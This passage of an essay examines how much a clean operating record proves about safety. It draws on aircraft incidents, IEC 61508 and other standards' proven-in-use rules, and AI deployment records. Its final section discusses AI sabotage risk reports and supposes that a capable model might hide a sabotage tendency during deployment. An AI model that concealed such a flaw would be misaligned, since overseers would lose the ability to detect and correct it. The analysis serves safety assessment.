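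After each stage without the mishap, the next can be longer still. The total risk over all stages is at most 10%, because there is at most a 10% chance that the design can cause the mishap at all. Before there is any record, however, the method gives no bound below 10%, even for the shortest first stage. The operator has to lower that figure with tests on a closed site, human supervisors or a stronger prior.

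*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification as a process of this kind. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, and a test programme might include only 1,000. Regulators cannot get enough evidence for the whole lifetime, but at first they need confidence only in the small fleet that will fly in the first six months. The record from those months then helps them assess the next six. If that first fleet makes 10,000 flights, the highest possible risk is 7.3% for an assessor with 90% confidence in the design and 0.7% for one with 99%. Most of the safety in the first stage still has to come from earlier engineering work.

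Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini contrast two extremes. Some vehicles work in small numbers in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, while others are cars sold to millions of private buyers for use on public roads. The crane's surroundings are simple and its makers are under less pressure to keep changing it, so its record stays relevant from one stage to the next. A growing car fleet usually also moves to new cities and receives new software. Its operator can use the table only if the new stage keeps the old conditions and software version, or if separate evidence covers the changes.

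## What a fleet's first serious failure shows

Growing a fleet in stages works only while each stage stays free of accidents. After an accident, the operator has to decide whether the other units may keep running. If a worn part on one unit caused the accident, the others are about as safe as before, but if a design fault caused it, every remaining unit has the same fault. An early accident makes it much more likely that the design has a fault, and a long clean record may not offset that.

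### One accident in 200,000 flights

Suppose a new aircraft type is either sound, with one accident per 10 million flights, or flawed, with one per 100,000. Before it enters service, an assessor estimates a 2% probability that it is flawed.

1. In 200,000 flights a flawed type has two accidents on average, so it has a 13.5% chance of a clean record. A sound type averages 0.02 accidents and has a 98% chance of a clean record.
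2. If the record is clean, the weight on the flaw is 0.02 × 0.135 = 0.0027 and the weight on a sound design is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96. The probability of the flaw falls to 0.3%.
3. The chance of exactly one accident is 27% for a flawed type and 2% for a sound one. The weights become 0.0054 and 0.0192, and the probability of the flaw rises to 22%.

The table adds a second accident and the estimated risk on the next flight.

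| Record | Probability of the flaw | Accidents expected per 10 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | 3 |
| 200,000 clean flights | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| One accident in 200,000 flights | 22% | 23 |
| Two accidents in 400,000 flights | 80% | 80 |

Each accident multiplies the odds of a flaw by 100, because a flawed type has accidents 100 times as often as a sound one. Each clean flight lowers the odds by only about one part in 100,000, so it takes about 465,000 clean flights to cancel the effect of one accident.

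The result depends on the prior. If the assessor had started with a 0.1% probability of the flaw, one accident in 200,000 flights would raise it to only 1.4%. If she had started at 10%, the accident would raise it to 61%. If she had been certain the type was sound, the accident would not change her estimate.

The probability that the type has the flaw also depends on how many flights the fleet has made. If the fleet has had only one accident in its first million flights, the probability of a flaw that causes one crash per 100,000 flights is 0.01%, because the type would probably have crashed about ten times by then. The same record is much weaker evidence against a flaw that causes one accident per million flights, which still has a probability of about 8%.

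So far the assessor has only counted accidents, but investigators usually learn something about the cause within days. Suppose that 90% of accidents to flawed types begin with a control surface moving by itself, compared with 5% of accidents to sound types. If the first accident began that way, the odds that the type is flawed rise by a further factor of 18, and the probability goes from 22% to 84%. This clue raises the probability slightly more than a second accident would.

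### The Boeing 787 batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston. A mechanic found flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nine days later, a battery of the same model, used as the main battery on an All Nippon Airways 787, overheated during a climb, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. Each battery had eight lithium-ion cells. In both cases one cell overheated and vented, meaning it burst open and released hot gas, and the heat spread to the others.

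According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing estimated before certification that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one such event in that time was about 0.5%, and the chance of two was about 1 in 74,000.

Two events are enough to reject the predicted rate but too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The best estimate is one event per 26,000 hours, with a 95% range from one per 7,200 hours to one per 215,000 hours. Even the lowest rate in that range is almost 50 times the predicted rate.

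The prediction came from the record of about 14,000 similar cells that the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had in industrial service, none of which had failed. GS Yuasa calculated a failure rate from the cells' total operating time, adjusted it for cell size and applied it to the aircraft. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells would be used, although only the aircraft cells would go through changes in altitude, for example.

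The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), on the Takamatsu event, also criticised GS Yuasa for calculating the rate at 60% confidence instead of the usual 95%. With no failures, that cuts the multiplier from 3.0 to 0.9 and the calculated rate by a factor of 3.3. The observed rate was almost 400 times the prediction, so the confidence level explains little of the gap. Most of it must come from differences between the industrial and aircraft cells or their conditions of use.

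Boeing had also underestimated how bad a failure could be. In a 2006 test, GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a development battery. The cell vented, but its neighbours did not, and Boeing concluded that overheating would stay within one cell. Unlike the batteries on the aircraft, the test battery had no ground wire. When Japanese investigators repeated the test, the overheating spread to other cells both times they connected the wire, but not when they left it off.

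The FAA began a review of the aircraft's critical systems four days after the Boston fire and grounded US 787s after the Takamatsu event. It let them fly again in April 2013 with a redesigned battery. Boeing had put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft.

Neither investigation established why the first cell short-circuited. The NTSB saw debris and wrinkled windings at the cell factory, which suggests a manufacturing fault. A new battery from the same production line could have the same defects. The NTSB also found that the high current needed to start the auxiliary power unit could overheat a cell. The main battery delivers only about a sixth of that current, so the Japanese investigators thought this was unlikely to have caused the Takamatsu failure.

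In January 2014, after the redesign, a cell in another main battery overheated at Narita airport. That made three events in fewer than 250,000 hours. If the redesign had not changed the failure rate, there would be about an 11% chance of at least two of the three events falling in the first 52,000 hours. The record therefore can't show that cells fail less often now. The stronger evidence for the redesign is that Boeing tested whether the steel box contains a failure. All three events also happened in January, and the Japanese investigators suspected that cold contributed. If it did, summer hours are nearly irrelevant and the relevant exposure is much smaller than 250,000 hours.

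### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor failed just after take-off and MCAS pushed the nose down four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

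A sensor failure affects one aircraft, but every Boeing 737 MAX had the same design fault. Its MCAS flight-control software relied on a single sensor and could repeat its command. FAA (2021) listed these as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. A bad sensor could therefore put any MAX in the same danger.

The fleet's flight count is only roughly known. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports that industry officials, using unofficial data, estimated about two catastrophic accidents per million flights when regulators grounded the MAX. Since there had been two accidents, that rate implies about a million flights. If flying grew steadily from 2017, about 600,000 of them came before the first accident and 400,000 between the two.

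The previous 737 model had one fatal crash per 10 million flights, according to Boeing's data. A type that is equally safe has a 6% chance of at least one crash in its first 600,000 flights, and about a 1 in 200 chance of at least two in a million flights. A regulator who grounded every type with one early crash would therefore sometimes ground a safe one. But the FAA also knew enough about the cause of the Lion Air crash to issue an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after it, telling pilots how to respond if the system went wrong.

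In a risk analysis completed in early December, the FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected the flaw, assuming an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds (AINonline, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019).

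If each aircraft makes 60,000 flights in its life, the fleet makes 288 million, and the forecast amounts to one accident per 19 million flights. At that rate, there was about a 2% chance of another crash in the 400,000 flights after the Lion Air crash. The second crash was therefore strong evidence that the forecast was too low.

The assumption about crews is the most likely source of the error. If the 1% of crews who react wrongly always crash, 15.4 accidents imply 1,540 false activations, or one per 190,000 flights. At that rate, a million flights would include about five. Three are known: the two crashes and the flight before the Lion Air crash, on which a different crew had the same problem with the same aircraft and landed safely. The forecast was about right on how often false activations would occur, but two of the three flights crashed. If 99% of crews could handle a false activation,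 the chance of two or more crashes in three would be about 1 in 3,400.

Three flights are a small sample, and other crews may have dealt with a false activation without reporting it. But it would take about 200 activations, instead of the three known, for two crashes to fit a failure rate of 1%. The FAA could have tested the assumption in a simulator. By the 3/T rule, about 300 ordinary crews would have to handle a false activation without a failure to support an upper bound of 1%. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, an independent review later criticised the agency's method for using subjective judgements in place of data.

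Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX once it had the forecast. FAA head Steve Dickson defended the decision, and Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. DeFazio also pointed out that similar analyses for other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. Fleet size weakens that comparison, since a forecast for 4,800 aircraft will be higher than one for 500 even if the two types are equally safe. The better argument for grounding was that every aircraft had a known fault and nobody had measured whether ordinary crews could cope with it.

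### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Air France and British Airways flew from 1976, had no fatal accident for 24 years. On 25 July 2000 one crashed shortly after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. The fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so that one crash raised its fatal accident rate from zero to more than 10 per million flights, the highest of any airliner.

Both figures were almost useless for comparing the aircraft with other types. Before the crash, the 3/T rule would have given an upper bound of at least 30 accidents per million flights, so the clean record was compatible with three times the rate that shocked people afterwards. After the crash, the 95% range ran from about 0.25 to 56 per million. Even an airliner with the 737's loss rate between 1988 and 1997, about one per million departures, would have had about a 10% chance of a crash in its first 100,000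 flights.

A rate calculated just after a first accident is also biased upwards, because the accident determines when people do the calculation. If accidents happen at a constant rate, the calculated rate is higher than the true rate for 63% of types, and at least ten times too high for about 10%.

The cause of the crash was more informative than the crash rate. A tyre ran over a strip of metal on the runway and burst, a piece of the tyre hit the wing, and fuel from a ruptured tank caught fire. Concorde tyres had burst before, and debris had sometimes pierced fuel tanks. As with the 737's rudder, these less serious events provided more evidence about the danger than 24 years without a fatal accident. Engineers lined the tanks and fitted stronger tyres, and the aircraft returned to service in November 2001. The airlines retired it two years later, after far too few flights to show whether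 the changes had made a crash less likely.

### How long to test after a repair

After a serious failure, the maker usually corrects the fault and asks for the product to return to service, and an assessor has to decide whether the failure still counts. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this problem, and grew out of discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system. The utility wanted to show with 99% confidence that the system failed on at most one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If one demand failed, the developers would have to correct the fault, and one proposal was to put the repaired software through the same test again.

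Starting afresh ignores the failure as well as the successful demands before it, so it is less strict than it seems. Software that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing the test each time. If the developers can repeat the test as often as they like, the software will eventually pass, even if their corrections make no difference.

Littlewood and Wright's rule keeps the whole record and assumes that the repair changed nothing.

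1. Start with a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible.
2. After j failures in n demands, update the prior. The result depends only on j and n, not on when the failures happened.
3. Find the smallest total n that meets the reliability goal with j failures in the record.
4. Subtract the demands already run. The software must complete the rest without a failure.

The number of demands required after a first failure depends on how the assessor states the goal. If the goal is 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, one failure raises the total from 4,602 demands to 6,635. If the goal is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, as in Salako and Muhammad's example, one failure raises the total from the same 4,602 to 9,229. The table shows how many further failure-free demands each approach requires after a first failure.

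| First failure on demand | Starting afresh | Bound on failure probability | Chance of 46 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Keeping the failure in the record is always stricter than starting afresh when the goal is a prediction, but when the goal is a bound, it is stricter only if the failure comes before demand 2,033. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction because 99% confidence in a bound does not limit how bad the system may be in the remaining 1% of cases.

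For a system that runs continuously, the reason is easy to see. After a clean record of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t + t₀), as Littlewood and Strigini calculated. With j failures in the record, Littlewood and Wright show that the chance becomes

[t₀ / (t + t₀)]^(j + 1).

After one failure, the fraction is squared, so it has to be about 99.5% for the result to stay at 99%. That requires a record twice as long. After a second failure, the required record is three times as long as the original test.

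Littlewood and Wright give a repair no credit because nobody knows how much the corrected fault contributed to the failure rate. Adams's figures for IBM software showed that many faults contribute almost nothing. An early failure may also be a sign of poor work or an overly complex design, in which case other faults are likely.

The rule could be more cautious, because a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model does not cover this. They left the problem open because modelling how repairs go wrong seemed hard.

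In the example of the aircraft that is either sound or flawed, the probability of the flaw is 22% after one accident in 200,000 flights. If the assessor gives the repair no credit, it takes about 465,000 clean flights to bring the probability back to 0.3%. If she is 80% sure that the repair removed the flaw, the probability drops immediately to 4.4%, and about 280,000 clean flights are enough. She needs evidence for that 80%, such as tests that reproduce the accident and show that the repaired design survives it.

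Supporting the original claim that the 787's battery would vent once per 10 million hours, at 95% confidence, would take 30 million hours with no ventings. With the first two events counted, it takes 63 million hours, and the event at Narita raises that to about 78 million. But a cell that vents inside the steel box is much less dangerous, so the evidence that the aircraft is now safe comes mainly from tests of the box.

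## Claiming credit for past operation under safety standards

Several safety standards allow a manufacturer to cite past operation as evidence that an existing product is good enough for a new safety role, but their rules differ greatly. Under the standard for cars, 20 million hours without a failure is enough to claim at most one failure in 10 million hours, but under IEC 61508 it is not. It is also 20 times what the railway standard recommends for its highest safety levels.

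### Two routes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has separate routes for the two kinds of failure. Under route 2H, a manufacturer uses field data to justify the failure rates of hardware parts, such as the valve's seals. Route 2S, for design faults, covers products that were not developed to the standard but have run long enough to suggest that serious faults are unlikely. Most manufacturers instead take route 1S and follow the standard's development methods from the start.

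Analog Devices uses "proven in use" for route 2S, but Intertek's *How Operational History Can Justify Safety Integrity Level Capability* (2026), a blog post from a certification company, uses it for route 2H. Confusing the two routes can lead to a serious overclaim, because a year without failures across 10,000 relief valves is good evidence for route 2H but very little for route 2S. Intertek calls proven in use one of the most misapplied concepts in the standard, partly because many manufacturers expect it to be the easier option.

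According to Omron and Analog Devices, a manufacturer who claims that a product is proven in use has to:

- analyse the effect of every difference between the old operating conditions and the new ones
- show that its way of collecting failure data is adequate
- provide a sufficient statistical basis for the failure rates it claims
- take account of the product's complexity and novelty, how much the plant's safety depends on it, and what would happen if it failed
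- limit the new use to the functions and interfaces that the evidence covers.

The standard gives no guidance on which differences in conditions matter. Analog Devices suggests looking at the temperature range, the clock speed, how fast the power supply starts up and the spread of inputs.

Manufacturers can also miscount the operating hours. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 units and credits each with 8,760 hours a year, for a total of 87.6 million hours. If 2,000 of the units are spares on a shelf and the rest run for 2,000 hours a year, the true total is 16 million hours.

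### The tables in Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 gives "initial guidelines" for using statistics to judge existing software from operational experience, and recommends the approach particularly for operating systems, library modules and compilers (quoted in Ladkin, 2015, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*). The annex's table applies the 3/T rule to the strictest failure rate in each SIL band, so every figure is ten times Ladkin and Littlewood's.

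| SIL | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Analog Devices explains that the two halves of the table match if a function acts exactly once a year. With a year rounded to 10,000 hours, 30 million hours then contain 3,000 demands. The halves don't match for a function that acts less often. The 10,000 relief valves would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months, but they need six years to meet 3,000 demands. A manufacturer who uses the hours column for such a function gets credit for time in which it did nothing.

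The annex warns that only people "competent in statistical analysis" should use its techniques. Ladkin and Littlewood object that it contains much less than a basic statistics course, so it is of little use to such people, and that it doesn't explain to anyone else what they would have to check before using them.

### An operating system with 100 million clean hours

In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, a client wants to run critical software on a real-time operating system, which is designed to respond within fixed time limits. The software performs a continuous SIL 3 safety function, so it must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. The client has logs of about 100 million hours in which this function never failed. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3 failures per 100 million hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, both well below the SIL 3 limit of 10.

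The record is long enough by Ladkin and Littlewood's table but only a third as long as Annex D's table requires. A longer record would not fix the argument, because the main problems are with what the hours represent.

The formula assumes that the system is equally likely to fail at every moment. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the counterexample of an operating system a few microseconds before an inevitable failure, when its chance of failing is 1. In the first few microseconds after start-up, the chance is almost zero, because nobody could use a system that failed then. Ladkin admits that someone could probably find a way around this example. An assessor never knows that a failure is microseconds away, so the case just before the failure proves little. But the chance of failure may well rise as a system keeps running, for instance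 if it slowly fills its memory.

The natural trial is therefore one complete run, from start-up to shutdown. If the machines in the logs restarted once a month, the record contains about 137,000 failure-free runs, and the upper bound is 2.2 failures per 100,000 runs. This is equivalent to the earlier bound for machines that will also restart monthly and do similar work. But if the client's plant shuts down only once every two years, the record contains no runs of the right length, just as short runs could not expose the fault in the Boeing 787's counter.

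The runs also have to be independent, but one run can affect the next through what it leaves in memory. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to generate random numbers. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story that someone once added code to clear that memory, and the random number generator stopped working properly. Ladkin thinks there are plausible ways to deal with this dependence, but the client would have to use one and document it.

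The client also needs evidence that somebody would have noticed every failure. An operating system that crashes may lose its own log, as happened to the sensor in Ladkin's earlier example. Finally, the client has to explain why the past runs are a fair sample of what the system will do in the new plant.

The client might be able to argue more narrowly that each interval between resets is one trial, so 100 million hours contain a very large number of trials. This requires that the safety function reset to a known state at fixed intervals and that nothing else in the operating system can disturb it between resets. The client can show that these conditions hold only by examining the operating system's design, which the count of hours was supposed to make unnecessary.

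Annex D nonetheless lists operating systems first among the recommended uses of its method. Ladkin cites this recommendation as a clear sign that the annex needs revising.

### Tighter rules for existing software

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer reuse software if the new use is "sufficiently similar" to the old one. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Ladkin, 2013) describes about three pages of stricter conditions that the German national committee had just finished. They would require the future use to match the recorded use in every statistical property that matters, and the recording to be truthful.

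IEC TS 61508-3-1, a separate specification published in July 2016, sets the requirements for claiming that existing software is proven in use for all or part of a SIL 1 or SIL 2 safety function (IEC, 2016). BSI's *PD IEC/TS 61508-3-1* explains that a reused function means one described in the software's requirements, such as opening a valve at a set temperature. A subroutine that has run for years inside many programs doesn't count as a reused function.

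The third edition of IEC 61508 extends these rules. According to IEC (2026), Part 3, which covers software, now includes the 2016 requirements in its main text and adds requirements for achieving systematic capability 3 and 4, the grades that components need for SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions. It also adds requirements for regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. IEC (2026) also lists new wording, explanations and examples in Annex D of Part 7.

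IEC had apparently not published the new edition by early December 2026. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November, and IEC still listed the parts as in development a few days later. The 2010 edition and the 2016 specification remain current until IEC publishes the new edition.

The new rules will not make evidence for the highest levels much easier to find. If the revised Annex D keeps its figures, a fleet of 10,000 units would have to run for 34 years without a failure to reach the SIL 4 figure of 3 billion hours. Experts also disagree about the annex. According to the 2022 mailing-list message *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, almost everyone agreed it was not enough, but a German committee formed in 2016 to work on the problem broke up.

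### Railways, cars and aircraft

The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends far less operation. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote its 2003 edition, which recommends a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, along with at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. They note that the standard doesn't explain these figures.

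A million hours is 57 units running continuously for two years. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 failures per million hours. This is in the SIL 1 band, 30 times the SIL 3 limit and 300 times the SIL 4 limit. The recommendation therefore makes sense only as a supplement to other evidence about the design.

ISO 26262, the standard for cars, requires 70% confidence rather than 95%, so a manufacturer needs 12 million hours without a failure, instead of 30 million, to show a rate of at most one failure in 10 million hours. A part that only just meets this limit has a 30% chance of running for 12 million hours without a failure and a 5% chance of running for 30 million. If one failure occurs, the 12 million hours required roughly doubles to 24 million. Analog Devices points out that carmakers use the result to show that the total failure rate is low, whether the failures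 are random or systematic, whereas IEC 61508 uses the same mathematics to judge systematic failures.

The strictest of the four car safety levels, ASIL D, allows one relevant failure in a billion hours under this rule. Demonstrating that rate takes 1.2 billion hours without a relevant failure. A common part can reach that total in one year if it is fitted to three million cars that each run for 400 hours. The rule counts only failures that reach the manufacturer and that it recognises as relevant, so a company that misclassified reports, as General Motors did with its ignition switch, could pass easily.

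DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists product service history among the alternative ways of meeting its objectives. It has no table of required operating hours. The applicant proposes how to count the hours, including how many copies were running independently, and must define in advance what counts as an error and propose an acceptable error rate. The regulator decides how much credit to give. The credit replaces some of the development evidence but does not give the applicant a certified failure rate.

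| Standard | Operation needed for one failure in 10 million hours | Changes | Failures | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 30 million clean hours at 95% confidence, or 300 million for SIL 3 in Annex D | Analysis of every difference between old and new use | Adequate data on failures of the function | SIL 1 or 2 for existing software under the 2016 specification |
| EN 50129 (2003) | 1 million hours and two years recommended for SIL 3 and 4 | Documentation of even minor changes | No counting rule in the recommendation | Support for SIL 3 or 4 |
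| ISO 26262 | 12 million clean hours at 70% confidence | Analysis of changes to the part and its use | Relevant failures reported from the field | Up to ASIL D |
| DO-178C | No fixed amount | Analysis of changes made during service | Problem reports, with errors defined by the applicant | Credit agreed with the regulator |

### The case for keeping old equipment

Many engineers think strict rules on past operation would exclude good equipment. In the 2013 discussion in which Squair argued against counting hours, Bertrand Ricque of the French company Sagem described the pressures on people who run chemical plants. Some, mostly in Europe, rightly do not want to replace equipment that works well with certified products that perform worse. Others, mostly in North America, want to use the same equipment elsewhere to keep fewer kinds of spare parts.

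Only the second group wants to reuse a record in a new place. If a valve stays where it is and handles the same liquids, its own record is directly relevant, but that record is usually short. A plant with 50 relief valves that each act once in 20 years sees 2.5 demands a year. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, it would need 12 years without a failure for SIL 1 and 120 for SIL 2.

Manufacturers could combine data from many plants, but Ricque knew of none with a solid process for collecting it. Customers usually throw away a broken circuit board rather than return it. The plants have better data through shared reliability databases. Ricque expected the stricter software rules to leave the route almost useless to plant operators, except perhaps for very small pieces of software inside a device.

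*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) shows how strict rules can favour the product with less evidence. After the sensor failures, the invented company corrects its software, checks it by mathematical analysis and sells 100 more sensors for harsh plants. They run for half a million hours without a failure. A new customer with similar conditions needs SIL 2, which requires 3 million hours of operation, so the company asks the customer to wait two or three years. The customer instead buys from a competitor that has followed the prescribed development methods but has little operating data, and the assessor correctly accepts the competitor's sensor under the standard.

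This is a good argument for requiring operating evidence from everyone, or for letting the first company combine its record with its analysis, but a weaker one for accepting a clean history alone. Ricque himself described a technician who has to justify reusing existing equipment after a few days of safety training. The technician sees no reason why something that has "never failed" should fail in a rather similar use, although nobody has defined "failed" or "similar" for him.

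*Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes an American supplier and its partner who wanted to use their software in new nuclear power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked Loebl to find grounds for accepting or rejecting the argument, but he doesn't report the outcome. The number of years isn't enough to calculate exposure without knowing how many copies ran and how often they had to act. One copy running continuously for 45 years logs about 394,000 hours, which is enough only for SIL 1 on Ladkin and Littlewood's figures.

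### Schäbe and Braband's minimum conditions

Schäbe and Braband, who work for the testing company TÜV Rheinland and for Siemens, look for the simplest set of requirements that makes the statistics valid. They use a theorem by Bronius Grigelionis about combining many streams of events. If a product has many faults that each cause failures rarely and independently of the others, the combined failures approximately follow the pattern required for the 3/T rule, even if the failures from each individual fault do not. The conditions of use must stay the same, outside influences must trigger the faults at random, and someone must restart the system after each failure.

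This allows a much wider range of programs than Ladkin and Littlewood's approach, because a program can keep some memory of earlier inputs. The theorem is less helpful if one fault dominates. For example, if the only serious fault in a fleet of aircraft is a counter that overflows after 248 days, the fleet does not have many small, independent sources of failure.

Schäbe and Braband propose three minimum requirements:

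1. The units must run in an environment that is typical of the intended use, including its variations, and the units must be similar to each other. A product with a corrected bug usually counts as a different product.
2. Every failure must be observable, and someone must record it.
3. Someone must record all operating times, including when a unit is out of service or no longer in use.

They accept conditions that are plausible and hold approximately. This is less strict than Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that patterns of use be identical, and it is enough only for modest claims.

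Their example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how hard the first requirement is to check. The machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband assume that 11 machines had given about 50,000 treatments without an incident by the day before the first overdose. They count each treatment as an hour of operation, so the record falls far short of the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1. If someone had counted treatments as demands, the same record would have passed Ladkin and Littlewood's figure of 30,000 for SIL 4. IEC 61508 rules this out because it requires the hourly measure for a function that acts more than once a year.

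On the same assumptions, the machines gave another 50,000 treatments by January 1987, and six went badly wrong. If the failure rate had been constant, the chance of all six falling in the second half would have been only 1 in 64. The exposure figures are rough, and the software probably changed too, but another possible reason is that one of the faults caused an overdose only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast.

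## Weighing billions of interactions with one AI model

A widely used AI model builds up an operating record far faster than any fleet of valves or aircraft. In the spring of 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them starts one conversation a week, ChatGPT handles a billion conversations every two weeks.

Almost none of the failures people worry about with an AI model are random hardware failures. Models choose their words partly by chance, so a question that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. But every copy has the same chance of giving the harmful answer, and starting a fresh copy does not change that chance. Such a failure is therefore systematic, like the wrong temperature limit, rather than random, like the worn seals.

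### How developers use deployment history

Anthropic cites its earlier Claude models when it assesses new ones. One danger covered in its *Risk Report* (2026) is sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument begins with what Anthropic expected before it tested the model, based first on experience with prior models, then on the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The results of tests on the new model come next. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same plan.

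METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these documents. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that this conclusion also held for future models within a stated scope. In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from that model was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

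That is a modest and reasonable use of a clean record. How much those weeks should count depends on how likely the feared failure was to become visible in that time. Suppose an assessor gives a 2% probability to a serious flaw. If the flaw would have had a 95% chance of causing a visible incident within those weeks, a clean record lowers the probability to 0.1%. But a capable model would have reason to hide a flaw such as a tendency to sabotage. If it would have hidden the flaw nine times out of ten, the probability falls only to 1.8%.

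Developers also defend gradual release by arguing that some problems appear only when many people use a model, and that it is better to find them while models are still fairly weak. This resembles the case for growing a fleet in stages, where each clean stage justifies a longer one. But an AI developer's next stage usually brings a new and more capable model, so much of the record applies only to the old one.

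### What a billion clean conversations support

If a model has completed a billion conversations and nobody has recorded a certain serious failure, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 3 failures per billion conversations. That would be an extraordinarily low failure rate for any safety function.

The rule treats all billion conversations as independent, but a million students who ask for help with the same kind of essay test the model in much the same way. Suppose the assessor sorts the conversations into 1,000 kinds of use, each with a million conversations, and judges the correlation ρ between failures within each kind of use to be 0.01. The beta-binomial model used earlier for groups of flights then gives an upper bound of 3.3 failures per million conversations. This is 1,100 times the raw figure, so the billion conversations provide as much evidence as about 900,000 independent ones.

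Both inputs are assumptions, chosen only to show the size of the effect. The table gives the bound per million conversations for other choices.

| Kinds of use | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 26 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 3.3 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 0.065 | 0.44 | 3.6 |

The figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and all of them are at least 20 times the raw bound of 0.003 per million. The design effect would raise the middle figure from 3.3 to 30. More conversations of the same kinds would help very little, since a second clean billion would lower the middle figure only from 3.3 to 3.05.

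Failures could also arrive in large clusters, which the bound doesn't show. In the middle case, a bad kind of use has about 1,100 failures on average. If users moved on to 1,000 new kinds of use, the next billion conversations could include three bad kinds and still be consistent with the record. A developer could then go from no failures to more than 3,000 in two weeks.

For some harms, the right unit is the demand rather than the conversation. If the assessor wants to know whether a model refuses to help make a chemical weapon, only conversations in which someone asks for that help count as demands. If these make up one in 10,000 conversations, the record contains 100,000 demands, and even with full independence the bound is 3 per 100,000 demands. The other 999.9 million conversations don't test the refusal, just as normal pressure doesn't test a relief valve.

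A record of this size is very good evidence about failures that are frequent and visible in ordinary chat. If a model insulted users in one conversation in 10,000, a billion conversations would contain 100,000 insults. Even if only one insulted user in 1,000 complained, the developer would receive 100 complaints. But if a model put a subtle security hole in one program in 10,000, users might never complain, because they could not see the hole. A model might also go wrong only on its second day of working alone, and a billion short chats would include no trial that long.

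### An update that lasted three days

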